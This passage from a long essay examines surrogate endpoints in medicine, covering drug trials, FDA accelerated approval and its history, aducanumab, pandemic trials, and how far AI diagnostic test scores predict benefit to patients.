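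How many Americans these drugs killed is disputed. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands a year at the peak. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease and found no bump in deaths as use of the drugs rose and fell. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. The highest estimates look doubtful, because many users were not like the patients in CAST. But Anderson and colleagues also report that total sales of this family of drugs fell slightly in the two years before the CAST results, so the new drugs were largely replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the national death rate would have stayed on trend however many people the new drugs killed.

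### Three ways a surrogate endpoint misleads

Fleming explains the failure with an account that he and DeMets first published in 1996. It is easier to follow with a small equation. If the effects simply add up, a drug's effect on patients is

total effect = a × b + c

where a is how much the drug changes the surrogate, b is how much a change in the surrogate alters the clinical endpoint, and c is everything the drug does to the clinical endpoint by other routes. A trial with a surrogate endpoint measures a. It gives no information about b or c, however many patients it enrols.

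Sometimes the surrogate is not on the causal path, so b is zero. Pregnant women with advanced HIV have more virus in their blood, which lowers their count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) and makes them more likely to infect their babies. A low CD4 count therefore predicts transmission. But Fleming would not expect a drug to protect the baby if it raised the mother's CD4 count without reducing the virus. He has similar doubts about prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that rises as prostate cancer grows. PSA helps doctors detect the disease and judge its course, but it doesn't make patients ill.

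The disease may also cause the same outcome through paths that bypass the surrogate. In a trial of 4,000 surgical patients who carried the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses, an antibiotic ointment reduced the share who still carried it after surgery to 4.6%, compared with 21.3% on placebo. Wound infection rates were practically the same, at 2.3% and 2.4%. Fleming suggests that the bacteria could have returned to the nose or reached the wound from the skin or gut. A surrogate can also miss benefits in this way. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, argue that short-term tumour measurements miss the longer-term effects of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that block signals restraining the immune system.

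In the worst cases the drug does harm outside the path, and c outweighs any benefit. Fleming thinks this happened in CAST. If suppressing extra beats prevented one death or cardiac arrest per 100 patients, the drugs' other effects must have caused 5.8 per 100 to produce the net increase of 4.8 that the trial recorded. In an antibiotic trial in AIDS patients, the doses that looked better on the surrogate also led to more deaths. Higher doses of clarithromycin cut the number of bacteria in the blood by 80% compared with the lowest dose, but deaths within twelve weeks rose from 5.7% on the lowest dose to 25.5% and 28.0% on the two higher ones.

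### What validation requires

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave two conditions that together make a surrogate valid. The surrogate must correlate with the clinical endpoint, and it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on that endpoint. People often check only the correlation. The second condition means that c, the treatment's net effect on the endpoint outside the surrogate, is zero, which is much harder to establish.

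Correlations among patients are easy to find and misread. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink on a drug usually live longer than those whose tumours don't. This could be because the shrinkage prolongs life, or because patients with milder disease respond better and would have lived longer anyway. In the second case, a drug that shrinks more tumours might not help anyone live longer.

To tell these apart, researchers compare whole trials, checking whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival. Fleming's example is an analysis of 18 comparisons from 15 trials of colon cancer drugs based on fluorouracil. The effect on the cancer's return within three years closely tracked the effect on survival at five years, so a later trial of a similar drug could reasonably stop at three years. DeMets and colleagues report a much weaker relationship for checkpoint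 inhibitors. Across 24 trials, the correlation with survival was 0.57 for tumour shrinkage and 0.42 for the time until the cancer grew, where 1 would be perfect.

Evidence that a surrogate endpoint predicts patient outcomes applies only to the kind of treatment studied, because another kind may have different effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Suppose that, for short courses of HIV drugs, fewer infected babies reliably means fewer deaths. Formula feeding also prevents HIV transmission through breast milk, but where the water is unsafe it can expose babies to other deadly infections. Counting only HIV infections would make formula feeding look much better than it is.

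Fleming ranks endpoints by how far one can rely on them.

| Level | Kind of endpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measure of benefit to patients | Survival, stroke |
| 2 | Surrogate validated for a disease and a class of drug | Blood pressure, for well-studied drugs |
| 3 | Unvalidated, but "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" | Undetectable HIV for six months in advanced infection |
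| 4 | Correlate that shows only biological activity | PSA in prostate cancer |

He puts most candidates at level 4 and says that validated surrogates are rare. Validating a surrogate requires many trials with the clinical endpoints it is meant to replace, so it is harder than proving that one drug helps patients. The effort is worthwhile only when many similar drugs are coming.

Blood pressure drugs met that condition. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers, gives an example citing a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. A company testing another drug from a familiar class can therefore run a trial lasting months and be fairly confident about the drug's effect on strokes, which would take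 years to measure directly.

HIV drugs show that even an unvalidated surrogate can be worth accepting. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (2020), by the German health institute IQWiG, describes how regulators approved the earliest ones because they raised immune-cell counts, without trials showing fewer cases of AIDS or fewer deaths. Untreated patients declined quickly and had no alternative, so the harm of approving a useless drug was small compared with the benefit of approving a good one. Regulators later accepted viral load as well, and *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and Taylor, 2022) lists it among the surrogates used for approval in the United States and Europe. The causal case for viral load is stronger than for a cell count, since the virus causes the disease.

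### How often surrogate results hold up

Between 1990 and 2011, three leading medical journals published 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as their main endpoint, and 157 of them (71%) were positive. Researchers followed up only 59 of the 220 with a published trial that tested the same treatment on clinical endpoints.

| | Clinical trial showed benefit | Clinical trial did not |
|---|---|---|
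| Surrogate trial positive | 24 | 20 |
| Surrogate trial negative | 3 | 12 |

(The 12 is what remains of the 59 after the other three groups, so it assumes that every other follow-up was negative on both counts.)

Of the 44 treatments that improved the surrogate, 20 (45%) failed to help patients. The surrogate trial was positive for 89% of the treatments that worked (24 of 27) and 63% of those that didn't (20 of 32), which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4. The invented AI file for the Alzheimer's drug had a ratio of 1.5, so these published, randomised results were no better at identifying treatments that help patients.

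A negative surrogate result was more useful than a positive one. It occurred for 11% of the treatments that worked and 38% of those that didn't, so it cut the odds of benefit by about 70%. Surrogates may therefore be better for deciding which drugs to drop than which to approve. These figures come from a small and selected group of treatments, since researchers don't choose at random which ones to follow up, and the true ratio for a positive result could be quite different from 1.4. But it would have to be far higher to match the ratio of 36 for a good trial that measures whether patients benefit.

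Trials that use surrogate endpoints also tend to overstate benefits, by more than 40% according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*. The paper gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. A later trial followed 4,447 patients for six years. Together, that trial and analyses of other trials showed no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure.

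### Voxelotor, umbralisib and melflufen

In November 2019, the FDA gave accelerated approval to voxelotor (Oxbryta), a drug for sickle cell disease. The surrogate endpoint was the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A sickle cell drug that was hyped in headlines is now suspected*, the evidence was one randomised trial in which 274 patients took the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks.

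Patients died in two later trials of voxelotor. One enrolled 236 children at risk of stroke, and eight died on the drug compared with two on placebo (Sickle Cell Disease News, *Pfizer withdraws Oxbryta from global markets, cites safety concerns*). The other enrolled 88 patients with leg ulcers, and eight died during a phase when everyone took the drug. If the two groups in the children's trial were the same size, chance alone would put at least eight of the ten deaths on the drug side about 5% of the time, so those deaths are worrying but not conclusive. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2025) also found more episodes of severe pain on the drug than on placebo, and preventing such episodes is one of the main purposes of a sickle cell drug. Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024.

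Umbralisib (Ukoniq) received accelerated approval in February 2021 for two kinds of lymphoma. The surrogate was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. BioSpace's *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong* describes how a trial in a related cancer, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, then found a possible increase in deaths. The FDA withdrew the approval in June 2022. Regulators might have waited much longer for this warning if the company had not been trying to widen the drug's use.

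Melflufen (Pepaxto), for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, also received accelerated approval in February 2021 based on its response rate. Its confirmatory trial, OCEAN, compared it with an existing drug, pomalidomide. Melflufen kept the cancer from progressing for longer, a second surrogate result in its favour, but patients who took it lived for a median of about 20 months, against 25 on pomalidomide. The difference in survival could have been due to chance, but the FDA withdrew the approval in February 2024.

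In all three cases, regulators or the company acted on mortality data from a later trial. The first public warning of possible harm came about five months after approval for melflufen, a year for umbralisib and more than four years for voxelotor, and patients were taking the drugs during that time.

### AI test scores as surrogate endpoints

A test score is a surrogate endpoint when people use it to predict how well an AI system will serve patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding what to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The gap was smaller on more typical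 emergency cases, at 80% versus 47%.

These scores measure a, how much better the system is at naming the disease in a written case. b is how much a better diagnosis helps the patient, which varies a lot. It can save someone with a treatable infection but change little for someone whose illness has no treatment, or whose doctor would have given the same drug anyway. c includes whatever else happens when a hospital installs the system. Doctors might order more tests and find harmless abnormalities that lead to surgery, or they might stop checking the answers and miss the cases the system gets wrong. The system could also help by giving doctors more time with patients. Nobody can learn the size or even the direction of these effects from simulated cases.

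A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening came much closer to measuring them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

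The fall in cancers between screenings is less impressive than the rise in the share caught at screening, but it matters more, because that share can rise without helping anybody. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and screening finds 74 of the cancers while the other 26 appear later. If AI then finds 30 more tumours that would never have caused illness, screening has caught 104 of 130, or 80%, but the same 26 women still fall ill between screenings. Cancers that appear between screenings have usually been missed or have grown fast, so a real fall in their number would mean that AI was catching some dangerous tumours sooner.

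If the 12% fall is real and comes entirely from tumours that AI caught earlier, it would raise the share of tumours found at screening from 73.8% to only about 77%. The rest of the increase must come from additional tumours that would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding these early may save some women and lead to needless treatment for others. Learning how often each happens will take longer follow-up, ideally long enough to count deaths from breast cancer. Such follow-up is possible in this trial but not in Microsoft's study, which used simulated patients.

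## Approving drugs early and testing them afterwards

Trials that count deaths take time, and in 1988 people with AIDS lived only about three years after diagnosis on average. The one approved drug, AZT, only delayed death and had severe side effects. On 11 October, more than 1,000 demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, with fake tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) describes how the organisers, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), had prepared them with a handbook of more than forty pages on drug approval. ACT UP wanted quicker approval for drugs that were safe and, in theory, effective. It also wanted to abolish double-blind placebo trials and have new drugs tested against existing or other experimental ones.

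The protesters found allies among conservatives and libertarians who wanted to deregulate medicines generally. Within a week, the FDA issued a rule promising faster approval of drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses. More concessions followed, and by the end of 1992 a drug could reach patients at any of four levels of evidence. The wording below comes from *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, a speech by Kessler (1994), the FDA's commissioner at the time.

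| Route | What the evidence has to show | Who can get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug is "promising" | People with HIV who cannot join a trial |
| Treatment IND (1987) | It "may be effective" | Seriously ill patients, while the drug awaits approval |
| Accelerated approval (1992) | An effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | Anyone with a prescription |
| Traditional approval | "Substantial evidence" of benefit | Anyone with a prescription |

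The model for accelerated approval was didanosine (ddI), which 26,000 patients received through the parallel track. Its maker applied for approval in April 1991 with uncontrolled phase 1 studies of 170 adults and 98 children. FDA reviewers then looked at immune-cell (CD4) counts from an ongoing controlled trial in which long-term AZT patients either stayed on AZT or switched to ddI. *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) reports that counts rose by about fifteen cells in those who switched and kept falling in the others. The FDA approved ddI that October, and by the following April the same trial had shown that switching helped patients modestly.

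### The activists who asked the FDA to slow down

Mark Harrington belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP. He saw the ddI approval as a hint that accelerated approval might work, but thought the next approval showed how easily a company could ignore the conditions attached. Hoffmann-La Roche's zalcitabine (ddC) was approved for use with AZT mainly on the basis of a small six-arm trial. In the only solid clinical study, twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. Roche promised follow-up studies but, Harrington writes, never carried them out. In 1993 another trial found that adding ddC did not help patients who had already taken AZT.

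In June 1994 Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. Fewer than 300 people had taken it, none for as long as six months. Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three allied groups asked David Kessler of the FDA not to invite the application. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) acknowledges that many people had accepted "a reduced evidential standard" when there were no treatments, but argues that patients now needed to know which drugs worked. Early approval would also affect later research, because investigators might feel obliged to test each new protease inhibitor against saquinavir, a drug of unknown value.

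The groups proposed a large, simple trial comparing two doses of saquinavir with a placebo. Almost anyone with HIV and a weakened immune system could join, and participants could take whichever older drugs they liked. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported a version of the plan in which the trial would have 18,000 participants and last two to five years.

Other activists were furious and accused TAG of trying to destroy accelerated approval. TAG did not get its 18,000-person trial, but Roche doubled one of its studies from 1,500 to 3,000 patients. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) lists trials with clinical endpoints already being well underway as the first condition for TAG's support. The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995, after CD4 counts rose by an average of 30 to 40 cells over 16 weeks.

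Abbott had adopted TAG's design for its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir. Patients with advanced AIDS took ritonavir or a placebo on top of any older drugs they chose, so nobody had to give up existing treatment. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months, and full approval followed almost immediately. The trial was quick because many participants were close to death and the drug worked well, whereas the protesters of 1988 had assumed that a placebo trial with a clinical endpoint would take too long.

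### What happens after the drug goes on sale

To get accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious disease that existing treatments do not handle adequately. The company tests it in a trial with a surrogate endpoint, usually response rate for cancer drugs. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. Response rate was the main endpoint for 84% of them, 69% relied on a trial with no control group, and the median trial had 143 patients.

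Once the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it at any price it chooses, but must also complete a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial gets harder once the drug is on sale, because patients who join may be assigned the older treatment, while those who stay out can get the new one from a doctor. Kessler described this problem as early as 1994. It also affected Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth that received accelerated approval in 2011. By then, American doctors were reluctant to let pregnant women risk getting a placebo, and most of the women in the confirmatory trial came from Russia and Ukraine. The trial did not produce results until 2019, when it found no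 benefit.

A company also has less reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once it can sell the drug. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, note that prices do not rise when a confirmatory trial shows longer survival. A company that doubts its drug therefore gains little from a positive result and could lose all its sales after a negative one. In 2022 a government inspector found that confirmatory trials were behind their original schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs whose trials were unfinished, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*.

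Most companies withdraw a failed drug when the FDA asks. Three have refused, and their drugs stayed on the market while they argued their cases. It took 11 months to withdraw approval of Avastin (bevacizumab) for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw approval of Makena. The third drug was melflufen, the myeloma drug whose patients died sooner than those on an older drug.

Patients can make withdrawal harder as well. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, costs $3.2 million. In its confirmatory trial, boys who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, new FDA leaders demanded that the company stop shipping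 it. Parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The original rules stated that confirmatory studies "would usually be studies already underway" at approval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require this. The law also requires companies to report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, lets the FDA set enrolment targets and deadlines, and creates a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals.

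The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) would count a confirmatory trial as underway only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is progressing well enough to meet it. If recruitment is likely to collapse after approval, the FDA may want every participant enrolled first. The draft allows exceptions, especially for very rare diseases. In September 2025 the agency approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living Americans, although the company had not yet begun enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial.

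Starting confirmatory trials early probably helps drugs reach full approval sooner. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Some of that gap may exist because companies with promising drugs start their trials sooner. Of the 102 trials, 81 had begun before approval, so the new power would have affected about one drug in five.

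The faster withdrawal procedure has had one real test, on melflufen, and took seven months. Companies also seem to accept withdrawal sooner than they used to. Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) won accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that patients in the 724-person confirmatory trial lived a median of 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 on older chemotherapy, though those on Zepzelca had fewer severe side effects. The company announced the result in June 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew that use less than four months later, in September.

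The 2022 law covers only accelerated approvals, and the FDA lets many other companies complete required studies after approval. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that the manufacturer study its safety in 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

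### How often early approval has paid off

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers all 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 that were more than five years old, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still pending. But only 20 of the 46 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

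At least nine drugs therefore won regular approval without showing either benefit. This can happen because the confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate endpoint. Of all 48 conversions in the study, the FDA relied on overall survival for 19, on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) for 21, and on response rates for most of the rest. The conversion rate is therefore a poor measure of how often drugs approved early turn out to benefit patients.

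A drug may remain in use for some time after its confirmatory trial fails. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) found 18 uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had failed or never finished. Companies had withdrawn 11 and the FDA had revoked one, but six were still on the label, two of them with regular approval. The withdrawals came a median of 1.6 years after the bad news. Guidelines for doctors took even longer to change. In May 2021 the main American cancer guidelines still recommended Avastin for breast cancer, nearly ten years after the FDA had revoked that use.

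A failed trial does not prove that a drug is useless, though. One of the six uses still on the label was pembrolizumab for liver cancer. The FDA's advisers voted 8 to 0 to keep it, and a later trial in Asia found longer survival. A rule that removed every drug after one failed trial would sometimes remove a good one.

Naci and colleagues estimated how early access to cancer drugs affected survival. They took 90 uses of cancer drugs with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020 and estimated how many patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received the drug for each use before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or withdrew it. They then used survival results from trials to estimate how long those patients would live on the new drugs compared with the older treatments.

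| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Medicare patients with early access | 178,708 |
| Life years gained by the end of 2022 | 76,164 |
| Share of those years from just three drug uses | 68% |
| Patients whose drug had no survival benefit in trials | 48% |
| Patients whose drug use was later withdrawn | 17% |
| Extra Medicare spending | $20.1 billion |
| Extra spending per life year gained | $263,371 |

The gain averages about five months per patient, but it varies widely by cancer type. Melanoma drugs cost Medicare about $26,000 for each extra year of life, and breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million. Breast cancer drugs with no survival benefit stayed in the early-access period for 36 months on average, compared with 16 months for those that had one, so most patients received drugs that didn't help them live longer. Early access to lymphoma drugs may have reduced the total number of years patients lived.

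An industry-sponsored study estimated a much larger gain of 263,000 life years. Naci and colleagues object that it excluded 47% of the eligible approvals and relied partly on non-randomised data. But the study also covered 911,000 patients of all ages, so the average gain was about three and a half months per patient, less than in the Medicare study. The two estimates of how much early access helps a typical patient therefore differ less than the totals suggest.

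The Medicare estimate could be too high or too low. It counts gains that were not statistically significant and leaves out harm from side effects that did not shorten life, but it also stops at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive because of these drugs. The cost per life year partly reflects drug prices, which the FDA does not control.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen stopped both of its phase 3 trials in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, the high dose seemed to slow decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the better trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted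 no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through the accelerated pathway because brain scans showed that it reduced amyloid, even though the agency's advisers had found the clinical data inadequate. The advisers had not voted on whether amyloid was an acceptable surrogate for clinical benefit, and three of them resigned after the approval. Accelerated approval is usually used before clinical data are available, but aducanumab's already were.

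Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare then restricted coverage of amyloid antibodies such as aducanumab to patients in studies, so few people took the drug. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to report on its confirmatory trial. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, so the trial will not show whether aducanumab works.

Researchers have learned more about amyloid as a surrogate from other companies' trials. The table gives the published results for three later antibodies, with clinical decline measured on an 18-point dementia scale and amyloid in centiloids, a standard unit for brain scans. A reading of 100 centiloids is typical of Alzheimer's disease.

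| Trial | Extra amyloid removed, compared with placebo | Decline prevented, in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 59 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Donanemab | 86 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 66 | 0.31 | No |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 56 | 0.19 | No |

*A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results, including those from the failed gantenerumab trials, support the surrogate. Several of its authors work for Biogen, but the argument is reasonable. All four effects are in the same direction, the drug that removed the most amyloid helped the most, and earlier antibodies that removed little plaque did not beat placebo.

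But a doctor with only the scans would have learned little about what to expect. In its first trial, gantenerumab removed slightly more amyloid than lecanemab did in its trial, but prevented less decline. Even in the successful trials, clearing most of the plaque slowed decline by less than a third, and people still argue over whether patients notice the difference. The antibodies can also make the brain swell or bleed, and measuring plaque doesn't reveal that risk. In the terms used earlier for surrogates, b is probably above zero but small, and c is a real harm.

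Aducanumab's approval therefore looks better now than it did in 2021, but only because other companies measured patients' decline. The company with the AI-designed Alzheimer's drug could not rely on those results, because its drug acts on a different target.

### Three decisions in the pandemic

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and hospitals were filling up. A French team reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, cleared the virus from their noses sooner. The study had 36 patients, no random assignment and a surrogate endpoint. The analysis also left out six treated patients who had not completed the course, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. President Trump promoted the drug. On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for some hospital patients who could not join a trial. To issue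 one, the FDA legally needs only a reasonable belief that a product "may be effective", the same phrase Kessler had used for the treatment IND.

Nine days earlier, a British trial called RECOVERY had enrolled its first patient. Its organisers at Oxford had gone from a draft protocol to a working trial in about nine days, mostly by keeping the design simple. Doctors filled in a short form, a computer assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. All the drugs were compared with the same control group. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients and discouraged them from giving unproven drugs outside trials.

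By early June, the RECOVERY trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. In the published results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June. An American trial of the drug had enrolled fewer than 500 patients when it stopped that month.

The next day, the RECOVERY team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did save lives.

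| Patients' condition at the start | Deaths on dexamethasone | Deaths on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| No oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients who took it. It did not help patients who did not need oxygen and may have harmed them, so a doctor who gave it to everyone would have treated some patients wrongly. This was essentially the trial TAG had wanted in 1994, with many patients, very little paperwork and death as the endpoint. It took about three months, and the organisers kept the requirements for randomisation, a control group and a clinical endpoint.

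The vaccine decision was a harder test because the FDA chose to wait. On 6 October 2020 it published its requirement that companies follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before seeking authorisation. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and the agency also wanted to see whether protection lasted beyond the initial antibody response. The White House had resisted the rule, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and Trump called it a political hit job.

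Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, when it had the safety data. The rule therefore delayed the application by 11 days. The delay may have been longer, because without the rule the company might have looked at its data sooner. More than 1,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day, so even a short delay mattered. Manufacturing continued in the meantime, which reduced the harm somewhat. By the final analysis there had been 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%.

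The two months could not reveal every risk. If none of about 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 7,000. Doctors found the rare heart inflammation in young men only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The rule was also meant to reassure the public. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who said they would take a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September, and many feared that politicians were rushing it. A vaccine can't protect people who refuse to take it, so I think the rule was reasonable despite its drawbacks.

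### What waiting for proof costs

People who argue that delay kills are right about cancer drugs. Naci and colleagues compared early access with waiting for the confirmatory trials, and estimated that Medicare patients would have lost 76,164 life years by waiting.

However, two-thirds of the gain came from three uses of drugs, and drugs with large effects are the quickest to prove. A trial needs about 90 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that halves the risk of dying, but about 840 to detect one that cuts it by a fifth. Trials of ritonavir and dexamethasone both gave answers quickly. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs that lengthened survival reached full approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others. The wait for proof is therefore shorter for the best drugs than the average delay suggests.

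Early approval can also lengthen the wait for an answer, and the threshold formula from earlier can include this. Let B be the benefit per year of selling a drug that works, and H the harm per year of selling one that does not. Suppose the confirmatory trial takes k times as long once the drug is on sale, and that the FDA then makes the right decision. Early approval brings the benefit forward by the length of the original trial, but exposes patients to a useless drug for k times that long. It does more good than harm on average when

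p > kH / (B + kH)

If B and H are equal and sales do not slow the trial, the drug needs a 50% chance of working to justify early approval. If sales double the length of the trial, it needs 67%, and if they quadruple it, 80%. If the trial never finishes, as with aducanumab, the drug must be certain to work unless something else takes it off the market.

About 43% of the cancer drugs that Liu and colleagues followed for over five years turned out to help patients. At that rate, early approval is worthwhile if a working drug does at least 1.3 times as much good each year as a failed one does harm. If selling the drug early doubles the length of its trial, the ratio must be at least 2.6. Many drugs for deadly cancers with no good treatment would meet either condition. A drug that replaces a decent existing treatment might not, because patients who take it give up something that works.

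Hospitals learned almost nothing about hydroxychloroquine by giving it to patients outside trials, and those patients could not help to test anything else. In the spring of 2020, patients died because doctors did not yet know that dexamethasone would help them. Enrolling more patients in the RECOVERY trial would have shortened the wait to find out, but faster authorisation would not have, because dexamethasone was already in hospital pharmacies.

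Few people who press for faster approval want to abandon proof altogether. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts about approving drugs on safety alone, and all of them rejected the idea. Insurers might refuse to pay for such drugs, so only patients with money could get them, and companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

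## What auditors check in the underlying data

All the likelihood ratios so far depend on the data being real. Suppose instead that companies fake a positive trial for 5% of the drugs that do not work. Useless drugs then pass about 7.4% of the time rather than 2.5%. For a drug with a 10% prior, a positive trial leaves a 58% chance that it works, down from 80%. Reducing the fraud requires someone to check the data, because larger trials only reduce chance errors. Even if they eliminated those errors, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 20, since 5% of useless drugs would still pass on faked trials.

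### How the FDA inspects a trial

A company seeking FDA approval sends the agency the data on each patient along with its own summary. The agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others, which catches miscalculations and conclusions that depend on one convenient choice of method. But they can't tell from the data alone whether a listed patient existed.

FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial, often those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. They compare the submitted data with the source records that staff made while treating patients, such as charts, lab reports, consent forms and the pharmacy's pill counts. They check that each patient met the entry criteria, took the assigned treatment and had the outcome the company reported. They also look for bad reactions that appear in the chart but not in the submission. If the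 FDA can't verify a site's data, it can repeat the analysis without that site's data, and in serious cases it can disregard the whole trial. Investigators must keep these records and let the agency copy them, so refusing an inspection is a violation.

Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 5% of a site's records are false and an inspector picks 60 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The inspector still has to recognise the false record. The inspector, not the investigator, also has to choose the sample, since a dishonest investigator would hand over only genuine records.

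The FDA inspects few trial sites, however. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that it had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005. The FDA's findings also tend to stay in its files. In a 2015 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the journalist Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations, including false information in 22 of them. Only 3 of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned the problems. The inspections helped the FDA make its own decisions, but doctors who relied on the journals would rarely have learned of the violations.

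### Werner Bezwoda's breast cancer trials

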